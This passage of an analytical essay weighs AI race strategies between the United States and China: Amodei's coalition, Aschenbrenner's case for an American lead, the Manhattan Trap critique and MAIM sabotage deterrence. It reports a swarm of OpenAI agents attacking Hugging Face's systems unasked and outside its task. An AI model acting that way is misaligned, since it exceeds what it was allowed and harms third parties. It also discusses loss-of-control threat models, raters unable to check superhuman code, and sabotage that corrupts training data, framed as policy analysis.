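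One commenter suggested that Tegmark and Amodei really disagreed about which danger is more likely. The commenter put Amodei's probability of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that he thought lasting authoritarianism was 50–75% likely unless someone acted to prevent it. Another pointed out that a lasting human tyranny is possible only if humans keep control of AI. Two people could therefore agree on how likely tyranny would be under human control, and on how bad it would be, yet support opposite strategies because one expects humans to lose control. If so, Tegmark and Amodei may largely agree on how bad each outcome would be. Tegmark did not think the guess about Amodei would justify the race, even if it were correct. In his view, someone who fears tyranny far more than extinction should still not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it, because nuclear deterrence already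 discourages both sides from attempting conquest.

Tegmark's own proposal is to develop only "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Each country would adopt safety standards for its own reasons, and AGI would stay off the market until someone could show that it was controllable. Critics complained that including "controllable" in the definition assumes the hardest problem is already solved. The proposal also involves some domination. Tegmark expects that once the United States and China had adopted standards, they would have a reason to join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into following. He does not count this as a drawback, just as Amodei does not count the coalition's superiority as one.

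### Good states and bad states

Another objection is that the entente divides the world into good and bad states by how they govern themselves. A government can be brutal at home without threatening anybody abroad, and a democracy can start wars. In the comments on Tegmark's essay, one person argued that a government accountable to voters would probably share the benefits of AGI more widely, but doubted that the United States would remain a true democracy. Another replied that people who live far from both countries are more likely to experience American bombs than Chinese ones. A third worried that an American president who controlled a powerful AI could end democracy at will.

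Amodei points to China's conduct as well as its form of government. In the DeepSeek essay he writes that China's government has violated human rights and "behaved aggressively on the world stage", and that it would be far less restrained if it matched the United States in AI. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted "run-the-table dominance" in the most critical technologies. These claims bear on how likely Chinese domination is and how harsh it would be, but they give no reason to trust the coalition.

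The republican objection applies even if the coalition is morally better than its rivals, because foreigners still have no vote in it. Some of the safeguards in Amodei's June 2026 essay treat citizens and foreigners differently. He wants to ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use because he thinks nothing could justify turning them on Americans, but he sees a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries. He also wants a court or legal review panel to be able to switch such weapons off. That might restrain their use abroad, but the people they were aimed at would have no say in the decision.

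*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who imagines a future in which a few companies control most resources and everyone else makes do with feeble AI. Liu says he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and that everybody should have cheap and open access to it. He admits that the systems he helps build may end his own career, but says he builds them because other companies would do so anyway. Amodei and Liu each fear living with the other side's lead, and both treat that fear as a reason to keep racing.

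### The lead as a safety measure

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two futures. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes in its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead and extending its lead. In the second, Chinese AI is only months behind and spreads quickly through China's army, China's economy and the poorer countries that buy cheap Chinese AI services.

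The company thinks the wide lead is achievable because chips limit what China's laboratories can do. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. By another estimate, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if controls were stricter.

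Anthropic also explains that authoritarian AI might be worse than earlier tyrannies because it could replace the human enforcers dictators have always needed, who may refuse orders. In June Amodei added that the resulting repression might be permanent. Hook had a stronger argument than Russell on this point, and permanent repression would justify a much higher d_r than past dictatorships would.

Anthropic's new argument is that a wide lead would reduce the risk of catastrophe by giving democracies "breathing room". It expects a close race to push companies into releasing models before testing them properly, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, which it thinks are most likely to succeed while the United States is far ahead.

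If this is right, the lead makes both catastrophe and rival domination less likely, and the only thing to weigh against it is friendly domination. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neck-and-neck race has a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 40% chance of Chinese domination. A wide lead reduces these to 10% and 5% but brings a 60% chance of friendly domination. Even someone who saw no harm in Chinese domination should want the lead, unless they thought friendly domination was more than a sixth as bad as a catastrophe. Support for the 2028 plan is therefore almost no evidence about d_r, even though most of the document is about the Chinese Communist Party.

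The weak point is that a lead gives extra time for safety only if the leader slows down. In Anthropic's good scenario, the few companies at the frontier are all American, and they would still be competing with one another. Anthropic doesn't say in that document that they would slow down. Neither scenario includes a loss of control or the two countries agreeing on limits as equals.

It is also unclear how complete the lead would be. Anthropic expects a continuing contest, with no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. A month later Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A 24-month lead is close enough to three years that the losing side would want to know which description to believe. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* compares his coalition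 to the alliances of the Cold War, but in the Cold War both sides had nuclear weapons that the other could not disarm.

### Slowing down without falling behind

By September, Amodei wanted the leading companies to slow down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had become much better at helping to build its successors, so progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. Also, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had asked them to and the attack was unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Damage on that scale would fall well short of a catastrophe, but he expected the danger to keep growing.

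Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He says that earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

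Amodei had moved closer to Tegmark on the facts and now agreed that progress could outrun people's ability to control AI. But he still wanted the United States to keep its lead, and he writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time without sacrificing the country's position. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. These controls would keep China from catching up while America slowed down by choice.

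Critics attacked the essay from both sides. China's commerce ministry condemned it, while Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that slowing down would help Beijing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, and how China would respond if America sought an overwhelming lead. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant. Tegmark made the same objection, and Amodei's own account of the OpenAI swarm makes it harder to dismiss than it was in 2024.

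The third step has another problem. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that makes it permanently second. If both sides agree to slow down while one stays ahead, the other accepts a risk of domination in return for a lower risk of catastrophe. China would agree only if it gave fairly little weight to domination, and Amodei gives a lot of weight to domination by a rival. Salib therefore thinks the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Amodei's plan is easier to defend as a temporary arrangement, but the 2028 document describes a growing lead.

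Pacing could also use up America's lead over China. Amodei wants an extra year or two for research, and in Anthropic's good scenario America is 12 to 24 months ahead. If American companies took that much longer to reach dangerous levels of capability and China did not slow down too, little of the lead might remain.

Someone who gives up part of a lead in this way implies an upper limit on d_r. Suppose that slowing down cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, raises the chance of Chinese domination from 10% to 25%, and leaves the chance of friendly domination unchanged. Slowing down is then better only if d_r is below two thirds. Anyone who thought Chinese domination was as bad as a catastrophe would not slow down.

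Amodei has not clearly made that trade, because he expects export controls to protect the lead while American companies slow down. His estimate of the danger from AI has clearly risen since 2024, which is enough to explain why he changed his mind about speed. Nothing in the September essay suggests that he now minds rival domination less, and at about the same time he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). His argument still leaves out the harm of friendly domination to people outside the coalition. We would learn how much weight he gives to rival domination only if the controls failed and he had to choose between slowing down and staying ahead.

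## What does the case for a decisive American lead accept?

Amodei leaves it unclear whether his coalition should be able to defeat a nuclear-armed rival. Aschenbrenner, who worked for a year at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, thinks the United States must be able to. He makes his geopolitical case in "The Free World Must Prevail", an essay in "Situational Awareness".

### Six premises

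1. Whoever has superintelligence can defeat anyone who lacks it, including nuclear powers.
2. China can compete to build it first.
3. A dictator who had it could make his rule permanent.
4. A treaty would not hold, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months.
5. A two-year lead would leave the United States time to make superintelligence safe, and a two-month lead would not.
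6. Once the United States is clearly going to win, it can offer its adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and they would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous weapons.

For the first premise, Aschenbrenner relies on the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's, and it destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expects a billion automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear power, he imagines sensors that can find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and factories that build thousands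 of interceptors for every missile. Nobody has built any of this, and Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power apply to all of it.

He thinks China could catch up by building faster and stealing technology it cannot invent. China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he thinks American laboratories are so badly protected that Chinese spies could easily steal their algorithms.

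The fifth premise draws on Aschenbrenner's former job. Developers train AI models partly by having people rate their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, the essay on control, he imagines a system that writes a million lines of code in a language it has just invented. A human rater would have no idea whether the code contained a security hole. He thinks that researchers can solve this problem, but that AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a year. He wants the leader to be able to pause for six months during that transition, or to switch much of its computing power to safety research.

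Unlike Anthropic in its 2028 scenarios, Aschenbrenner says plainly that the leader should give up some of its lead. He also admits that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. The premise therefore depends on American companies or the American government behaving better than he had seen them behave.

### What he expects in a tight race

If all six premises are true, a long lead makes both catastrophe and Chinese domination less likely. We can therefore infer almost nothing about d_r, the weight he puts on rival domination, from his preference for a long lead, and the same is true of Anthropic's similar choice.

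Aschenbrenner writes that with a lead of only two months, the United States would "almost certainly race, no holds barred", and that even a narrow win would probably be a pyrrhic victory. He describes the country as unable to slow down in this situation, but it could do so if it accepted that China would probably finish first. He never considers that option, which suggests that he thinks it would be about as bad as the race or worse.

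The following numbers are invented, but they fit his description.

| | Catastrophe | Friendly domination | Rival domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race China closely | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Let China go first | 15% | 0% | 85% |

Racing is better only if d_r is at least 0.45 + (0.55 × d_f). To favor racing, someone who sees no harm in American domination must therefore think Chinese domination is at least 45% as bad as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks American and Chinese domination are equally bad must think either one is at least as bad as a catastrophe.

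This inference is uncertain for two reasons. First, Aschenbrenner is predicting what a frightened government would do, and he may think it would be wrong, although he writes that the United States "must win" and makes no exception for a close race. Second, he may think that China would be just as likely to lose control if it went first, since he suggests it might take less care. If the risk of catastrophe were 40% in both rows, racing would make sense for anyone who thought Chinese domination even slightly worse than American domination.

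He says he is "not a doomer" and that misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, is probably not the biggest risk from AI. In a footnote he puts new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and "unknown unknowns" first, then adds that authoritarians might dominate "for billions of years". We can't get a weight from this ranking, because it combines how likely each risk is with how bad it would be. But anyone who takes billions of years literally, and cares about the people who would live through them, should set d_r very high.

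### Noninterference by permission

On Pettit's account, a promise of noninterference from an unbeatable power leaves the other side dominated. Aschenbrenner's timing makes this worse, because he would have Washington make the offer when China knows it cannot win and so has little means of enforcing the promise. If Washington made the same promise while Chinese missiles could still reach American cities, China could punish a breach. The guarantee would be worth much more to China, but the United States would have to stop short of a decisive advantage.

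An early offer might also be safer for the United States. Aschenbrenner expects a limited period in which every country has a strong incentive to disable its rivals' AI data centres before one side gains a permanent lead, and he hopes the deal will prevent last-ditch attacks. If the deal came only once the winner was obvious, the United States would already have faced much of that danger.

The terms are also less generous than "noninterference" suggests, because keeping dangerous weapons from spreading would require somebody to check what China was doing with AI and stop it if necessary. On Pettit's view of sovereign liberties, a rule that kept superintelligence from everyone might dominate nobody, but Aschenbrenner's rule would let one country keep it and police the others.

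Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear bargain, in which countries gave up the bomb in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power, and American military strength backed the arrangement. The Soviet Union kept its own arsenal, so that bargain never left it at the mercy of the United States. Aschenbrenner's settlement would put China in the position of a country that had agreed not to build a bomb. Many such countries have done well, often under an ally's protection, but few people in Beijing would regard the change as noninterference.

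### Many values and one enforcer

Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. He would rather trust experiment, competition and the correction of errors than anyone's grand plan. He also writes that anyone who has superintelligence will find it hard to resist crushing opposition and imposing such a plan.

Yet he wants the United States to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". If Washington chose bad norms, no competitor could show that other norms worked better, and nobody outside could make it change course. His own argument for pluralism counts against anyone having this kind of power, including the United States.

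Aschenbrenner could answer that the norms would be narrow. A ban on engineered plagues leaves people free to disagree about religion, economics and nearly everything else, much as Texas and California differ under one federal government that controls all the nuclear weapons. But Texans and Californians elect that government. Aschenbrenner relies on "the wisdom of the Framers", and the US Constitution they wrote gives foreigners hardly any of the ways Americans have to restrain their rulers.

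Even Americans might become less protected from abuse of power. Aschenbrenner fears robot soldiers in China because they would never refuse an order or join a coup. American robot soldiers could be just as obedient to a president, so the government-run AI project Aschenbrenner proposes would need some other way to prevent abuse.

### The official race

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI supplies its highest priority rating. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that everyone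 seemed to be heading for AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover.

The Commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. In the recommendation and in its summary of US-China technology competition, it warned about economic dependence on China, weaker deterrence in the Pacific and the loss of American military superiority, but did not mention the danger of losing control of AGI. It also said in the summary that Xi Jinping's concentration of personal power had made miscalculation and conflict more likely, but it didn't consider whether an American crash programme might do the same.

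The Trump administration made winning the AI race its official goal in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). The plan opens with a statement from Trump that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Dominance here mostly means market share and military strength. According to the plan's introduction, the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

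The White House discusses more dangers than the Commission did:

- criminals or hostile states misusing AI for cyberattacks
- chemical, biological and nuclear weapons
- theft of American technology
- models whose workings even their makers poorly understand

It also calls for research on controlling AI, mainly so that the armed forces can rely on AI when lives are at stake. Its passages on national-security risks and on control don't discuss superintelligence, a permanent loss of control, or a war that the race might start.

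These omissions matter a great deal in the cost formula. If racing adds nothing to the risk of catastrophe and only changes who dominates, it makes sense for anyone who even slightly prefers American to Chinese domination. An official who leaves out the catastrophe therefore doesn't need a high d_r to support the race.

The White House plan also calls for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software so that allies don't come to depend on rivals' technology, but it doesn't treat their dependence on American suppliers as a problem. If allies sell China what America refuses to sell, the plan suggests secondary tariffs and a rule that extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Pettit would count these penalties on allies as interference.

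However, the White House reduces dependence by encouraging companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and keep running without the developer's permission, and which Washington could not easily take back. China can download them too, so a government that expected a few months' lead to decide who rules the world would have good reason to discourage their release. The administration may not believe Aschenbrenner's first premise. If so, when it talks of dominance, it means winning a more ordinary contest than the one he describes.

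In a September 2026 declaration that Rendall and colleagues quote, Trump still described AI as a race in which the winner takes everything, a description that includes no risk except losing.

### The Manhattan Trap

The most direct criticism of Aschenbrenner's argument accepts its main assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that the United States would have little reason to race if these assumptions were false, but that if they are true, racing leads to three dangers, all of which a country would have to get past to win.

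The first danger is war. If American superintelligence would make China's nuclear weapons useless, China has a reason to attack American data centres before the superintelligence is finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. In a series of war games about an AI race, cited by Katzke and Futerman, the countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

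They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no one to race. The United States might hide its project, but data centres on that scale are hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, which requires a close race. Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead because a close race is unsafe, yet an obvious two-year lead gives China the strongest reason to attack. Keeping the algorithms secret creates a similar dilemma, because the lead disappears if China can steal them, and China has more reason to use force if it can't.

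The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely it is, but they argue that their first assumption makes it more likely and worse. An AI able to defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. And a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability, since rivals could match gradual progress or intervene in time. A sudden leap leaves the least time to test whether methods of control still work.

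The third danger is that the winner might stop being a democracy. A few officials or executives would control a system more powerful than the rest of the country, and they would have built it quickly and in secret. This affects the weights as well as the probabilities. Someone who gives friendly domination a low weight, d_f, because Washington answers to voters should raise it if the race makes Washington less answerable. That weakens the case for racing, because friendly domination is then closer to being as bad as rival domination.

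### A race or a test of trust?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than one chance in nine that its rival will do the same. Even quite unreliable inspections could therefore be good enough. Katzke and Futerman expect them to work fairly well, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and because inspectors could check those sites without learning much about other military work. They admit that this would change if developers could train superintelligence at smaller or more scattered sites. AI companies have also begun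 using their commercial models to help build the next ones, so inspectors might struggle to tell ordinary business from a superintelligence project.

A footnote to Aschenbrenner's essay, written before their paper, contains the best reply from the other side. He argues that the arms treaties of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads. If one side had cheated and built a few hundred more, the other could still have destroyed it. A world with no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, because the first country to rebuild a few could threaten all the others. A ban on superintelligence resembles the second case, because if a few months' lead is decisive, a country could use a secret project to dominate the rest.

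Their own assumption works against them here, since a decisive advantage makes cheating more rewarding as well as the race more dangerous. The crucial payoff is the 2 for racing alone. If it were 12, each country would do better by cheating even if it were certain the other would keep its word, and the treaty would have to rely on punishment.

Katzke and Futerman assign a low value to cheating because a country that cheats still risks an attack, an uncontrollable AI and the collapse of its own institutions. This is convincing only if governments believe they face those risks. A president who thinks American engineers have a 99% chance of keeping control may value cheating at 12, and so may a Chinese leader with the same confidence in Chinese engineers. The trust dilemma therefore requires both governments to fear their own AI, and Trump's slogan shows no sign of that fear.

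Another example in the paper shows how much the decision to build a superintelligence depends on the weights. The United States thinks that if it builds one, it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. If it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will. Katzke and Futerman count a Chinese success as equally bad whether it ends in loss of control or Chinese military supremacy, so d_r is 1. A government that cares only about its own survival therefore builds the superintelligence.

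The same choice would make sense with a d_r of only a half if every Chinese success led to domination and American domination did no harm. But the government in the example ignores the harm to people who would live under American domination, because that harm falls on other countries. If it counted that harm, it should build only if d_f were less than about a ninth, even with d_r at 1, because building gives a 90% chance of friendly domination.

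### The forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's timetable looked reckless to many readers. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) pointed out that surveyed AI researchers did not expect a 50% chance of automating their own work until about 2060, and argued that language models could not really reason. He worried that leaders who thought a decisive battle was three years away could justify almost anything, and noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same forecast.

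The forecast has held up much better than the criticism. Aschenbrenner suggested that AGI would arrive in about 2027, and that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. *Retrospective Book Review*, a group's rereading of the essays a year after publication, judged the second prediction clearly right for homework and exams. By November 2026, METR was measuring public models on software tasks that take skilled people more than a day. These models can't yet match people at most mental work, but 2027 is now a much more plausible date for AGI than 2060. Kannegieter's worry about what frightened leaders might do is, if anything, more pressing.

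Aschenbrenner was partly right about China. In 2024 he rated China's best models as no better than those of second-tier American companies, but predicted that the country could become a serious competitor. Seven months later, DeepSeek nearly matched the leading American models. He was less accurate about chips. He expected electricity and construction to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, although he called the number of chips China could make a critical open question. By 2026, Anthropic thought chip shortages were holding back China's laboratories.

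These shortages have not given the United States the margin Aschenbrenner wanted. In May 2026, Anthropic still described a lead of 12 to 24 months as something better policy could achieve by 2028. If AGI arrives in 2027, it may arrive during the close race he thought would be so dangerous. He could then no longer recommend a long lead as the answer to both tyranny and catastrophe, and would have to say whether the United States should race anyway, slow down and risk Chinese domination, or try the kind of treaty he had called fanciful.

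## What does mutual deterrence by sabotage protect, and what does it risk?

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want their side to win by a large enough margin that it can be careful. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that rivals would let anybody win. They expect any government that sees another nearing superintelligence to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and they want to turn that expectation into a stable system of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

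### Three plans they reject

Under the hands-off strategy, the government requires no tests for dangerous abilities and lets chipmakers sell to anyone. It also lets companies publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Supporters believe that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI gives attackers the advantage with engineered viruses and attacks on power grids, and they expect terrorists to exploit this.

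A voluntary moratorium would pause development once AI could, for example, hack well or operate by itself. But militaries want exactly those abilities, and without a way to check, each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret and would carry on too. *Superintelligence Strategy* raises these objections to an unenforced halt, and its own plan includes enforcement.

The monopoly strategy is the American crash programme that the U.S.-China Commission recommended. Satellites could easily detect such a project, many of its best researchers would be Chinese nationals, and China would respond before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman also feared an attack and wanted governments to agree not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues think the danger of attack could itself stop governments from racing.

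### A threat whether or not the rival keeps control

A rival that built a superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and get everyone killed. Governments that disagree about how controllable AI is may therefore still agree that a rival's project must not succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that promises would not help, since Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

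To see how the two fears combine, suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control and a 90% chance of ending in domination. Suppose also that sabotage has a 20% chance of starting a catastrophic war, a 50% chance of stopping the project, and a 30% chance of achieving nothing.

| | Catastrophe | Rival domination | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 90% | 0% |
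| Sabotage | 23% | 27% | 50% |

Sabotage is better than doing nothing only if d_r, the weight on rival domination, is more than about 0.21. But if the project has a 50% chance of ending in loss of control, sabotage lowers the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 35%. Even a government that saw no harm in being dominated should then choose sabotage.

A government's threat of sabotage is therefore most believable when it fears that its rival will lose control of its AI. When it trusts the rival's engineers to keep control, the threat is believable only if the government would rather risk war than be dominated.

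### From spying to air strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly serious measures:

1. Spies find out what a rival's AI projects are doing.
2. Insiders and hackers secretly corrupt the training data or spoil the training process.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that data centres depend on.
4. Armed forces strike the data centres, which the authors think will probably be unnecessary.
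5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They call attacks on AI projects "maiming attacks" and say they are not urging anyone to launch one. In their view, the vulnerability that makes deterrence possible already exists, because laboratories are easy to spy on and the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily.

This is not how nuclear deterrence works. A nuclear power protects its missiles so that they can survive an attack and hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show why that protection is missing from an AI race. In the model, a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

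> (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where I is the cost of acting, π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, and D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. If I is 5 and D is 100, the prize must be worth 110 when π is 0.5, and 950 when π is 0.1. Missiles that can survive a strike make π very small, so hardly any prize is big enough.

A state that falls behind in an AI race has no such second strike. If the leader keeps control of its AI, it can dominate the follower, and if it loses control, both face catastrophe. The follower therefore has to punish the leader before the leader finishes building the AI, so MAIM depends on AI projects being unable to survive an attack.

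Most of the measures Hendrycks and colleagues propose to keep this arrangement stable are meant to prevent misunderstandings or limit damage. Governments would tell each other in advance how they might escalate, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They would improve their cyberweapons so that they did not need missiles. They would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They would let rivals inspect these data centres, perhaps using AI that could confirm what a project was doing without revealing its secrets. Rivals could then spare those that only run ordinary consumer services.

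### Terrorists and chip factories

Deterrence does little against terrorists, who may not care about retaliation. The strategy's second part, nonproliferation, therefore tries to keep dangerous AI away from them, much as governments restrict the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling. Developers would guard their model weights, train their models to refuse to help with attacks, and monitor them. They would not publish the weights of models with expert skills in virology or cyberattack.

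Nonproliferation conflicts with deterrence because if laboratories guard their weights very well, rival governments can no longer see inside them or sabotage them quietly. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, concludes that a supporter of MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. A laboratory could in principle keep out terrorists while remaining open to Chinese intelligence, but this would be hard to get exactly right.

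The third part, competitiveness, lets countries pursue nearly every advantage short of supremacy. The United States would make more of its own advanced chips in case of a war over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's best. It would also buy drones and other AI weapons, write laws for AI agents, and help its society cope with automation. Rivals would keep competing, each trying not to fall far behind.

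### "Better dead than Red"

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the slogan that Russell and Hook argued over to warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seemed worse. If several governments accepted that risk, they would be gambling with everyone's lives.

As a contrast, *Superintelligence Strategy* cites Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Calculations put the actual risk below that, and the work went ahead. The paper calls for governments to stay close to Compton's threshold.

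These two numbers imply very different weights. Suppose a government can either race, and win unless it loses control of its AI, or stay out and be certain of domination by its rival. If it sees no harm in dominating others, the expected harm from racing is just the risk of losing control, and the harm from staying out is d_r. A government that accepts a 10% risk must then have a d_r of at least 0.10, while one that refuses any risk above three in a million must have a d_r of at most 0.000003, less than a thirty-thousandth as much. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the lower value would make a hostile government's rule over the whole world no worse than about 24,000 deaths.

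Few people hold that extreme view. But a government that thought domination by a friendly power was as terrible as domination by a rival could keep to Compton's threshold without holding it, because it would gain nothing by winning the race.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue instead that deterrence changes the options. A government can stay out of the race without being dominated, because it can sabotage its rival. If it races, it probably won't win, because its rival can do the same. If both claims are true, racing adds danger and achieves very little, so a government can refuse to race however much it fears its rival.

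Mutual deterrence keeps a government near Compton's threshold only if the government believes that sabotage would stop both its rivals' projects and its own. Suppose sabotage would stop a rival 99% of the time, but a government thinks its own project is safe from attack. If its d_r is 0.5, it should accept a 0.5% risk of losing control (0.5 × 1%) to remove the remaining 1% chance of domination. That risk is more than 1,600 times Compton's threshold.

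A government also faces the choice between domination and catastrophe again if it discovers a rival's project too late, or if its attacks fail. It can then race, give in, or escalate towards war. Most criticism of MAIM is about how likely this situation is.

### Where is the red line?

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, was an early critique. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, is more systematic and compares the scheme with seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which a rival's conduct triggers an attack. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, others must be able to see it cross, and both sides must know where the line is.

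Hendrycks and colleagues mainly have in mind what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. MIRI's essay objects that drawing the line there leaves almost no margin for error, because by then superintelligence might be very close. A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Almost any general improvement moves a country closer to it, since a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities may improve after training as people build better tools around it.

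Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to respond. They also say a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without defining "devastating", and no enemy has tested the threat by bringing down the power grid. Governments could begin with a vague line and clarify it in talks. If talks failed, minor sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

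The reply is convincing about vague threats in general, but automating research isn't sudden and unmistakable the way bringing down a power grid is. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that an intelligence explosion is arguably already in its early stages, since AI coding agents do so much of the engineering. People still direct much of that work, so nobody has clearly crossed the line. But a government that waited until human researchers were no longer needed at all might wait too long.

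### Could anyone see it coming?

Spies would have to judge how far a rival's secret project had got, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges. The RAND critics doubted that intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that developers might spread training across many sites or hide it underground. Even if spies could see the project, they might misjudge how dangerous the resulting AI would be.

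Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept them. MIRI's essay points out that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see without inspections. It could instead threaten targets unrelated to secret AI projects until its rival let the inspectors in, but that would be blackmail on a scale with no clear precedent.

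Hendrycks and Khoja answer that laboratories' security is so poor that capable intelligence agencies can already get what they need. They also say that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but uncertainty about a rival's progress is a bigger problem for a government that has promised to attack at a certain point than for one that has promised not to attack, because the first must keep guessing whether its rival has reached that point.

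### Would sabotage work?

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI's essay. AI developers could limit the damage from a similar attack by switching off the power, and recover from corrupted training by restoring an earlier saved copy. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both down but never stopped either.

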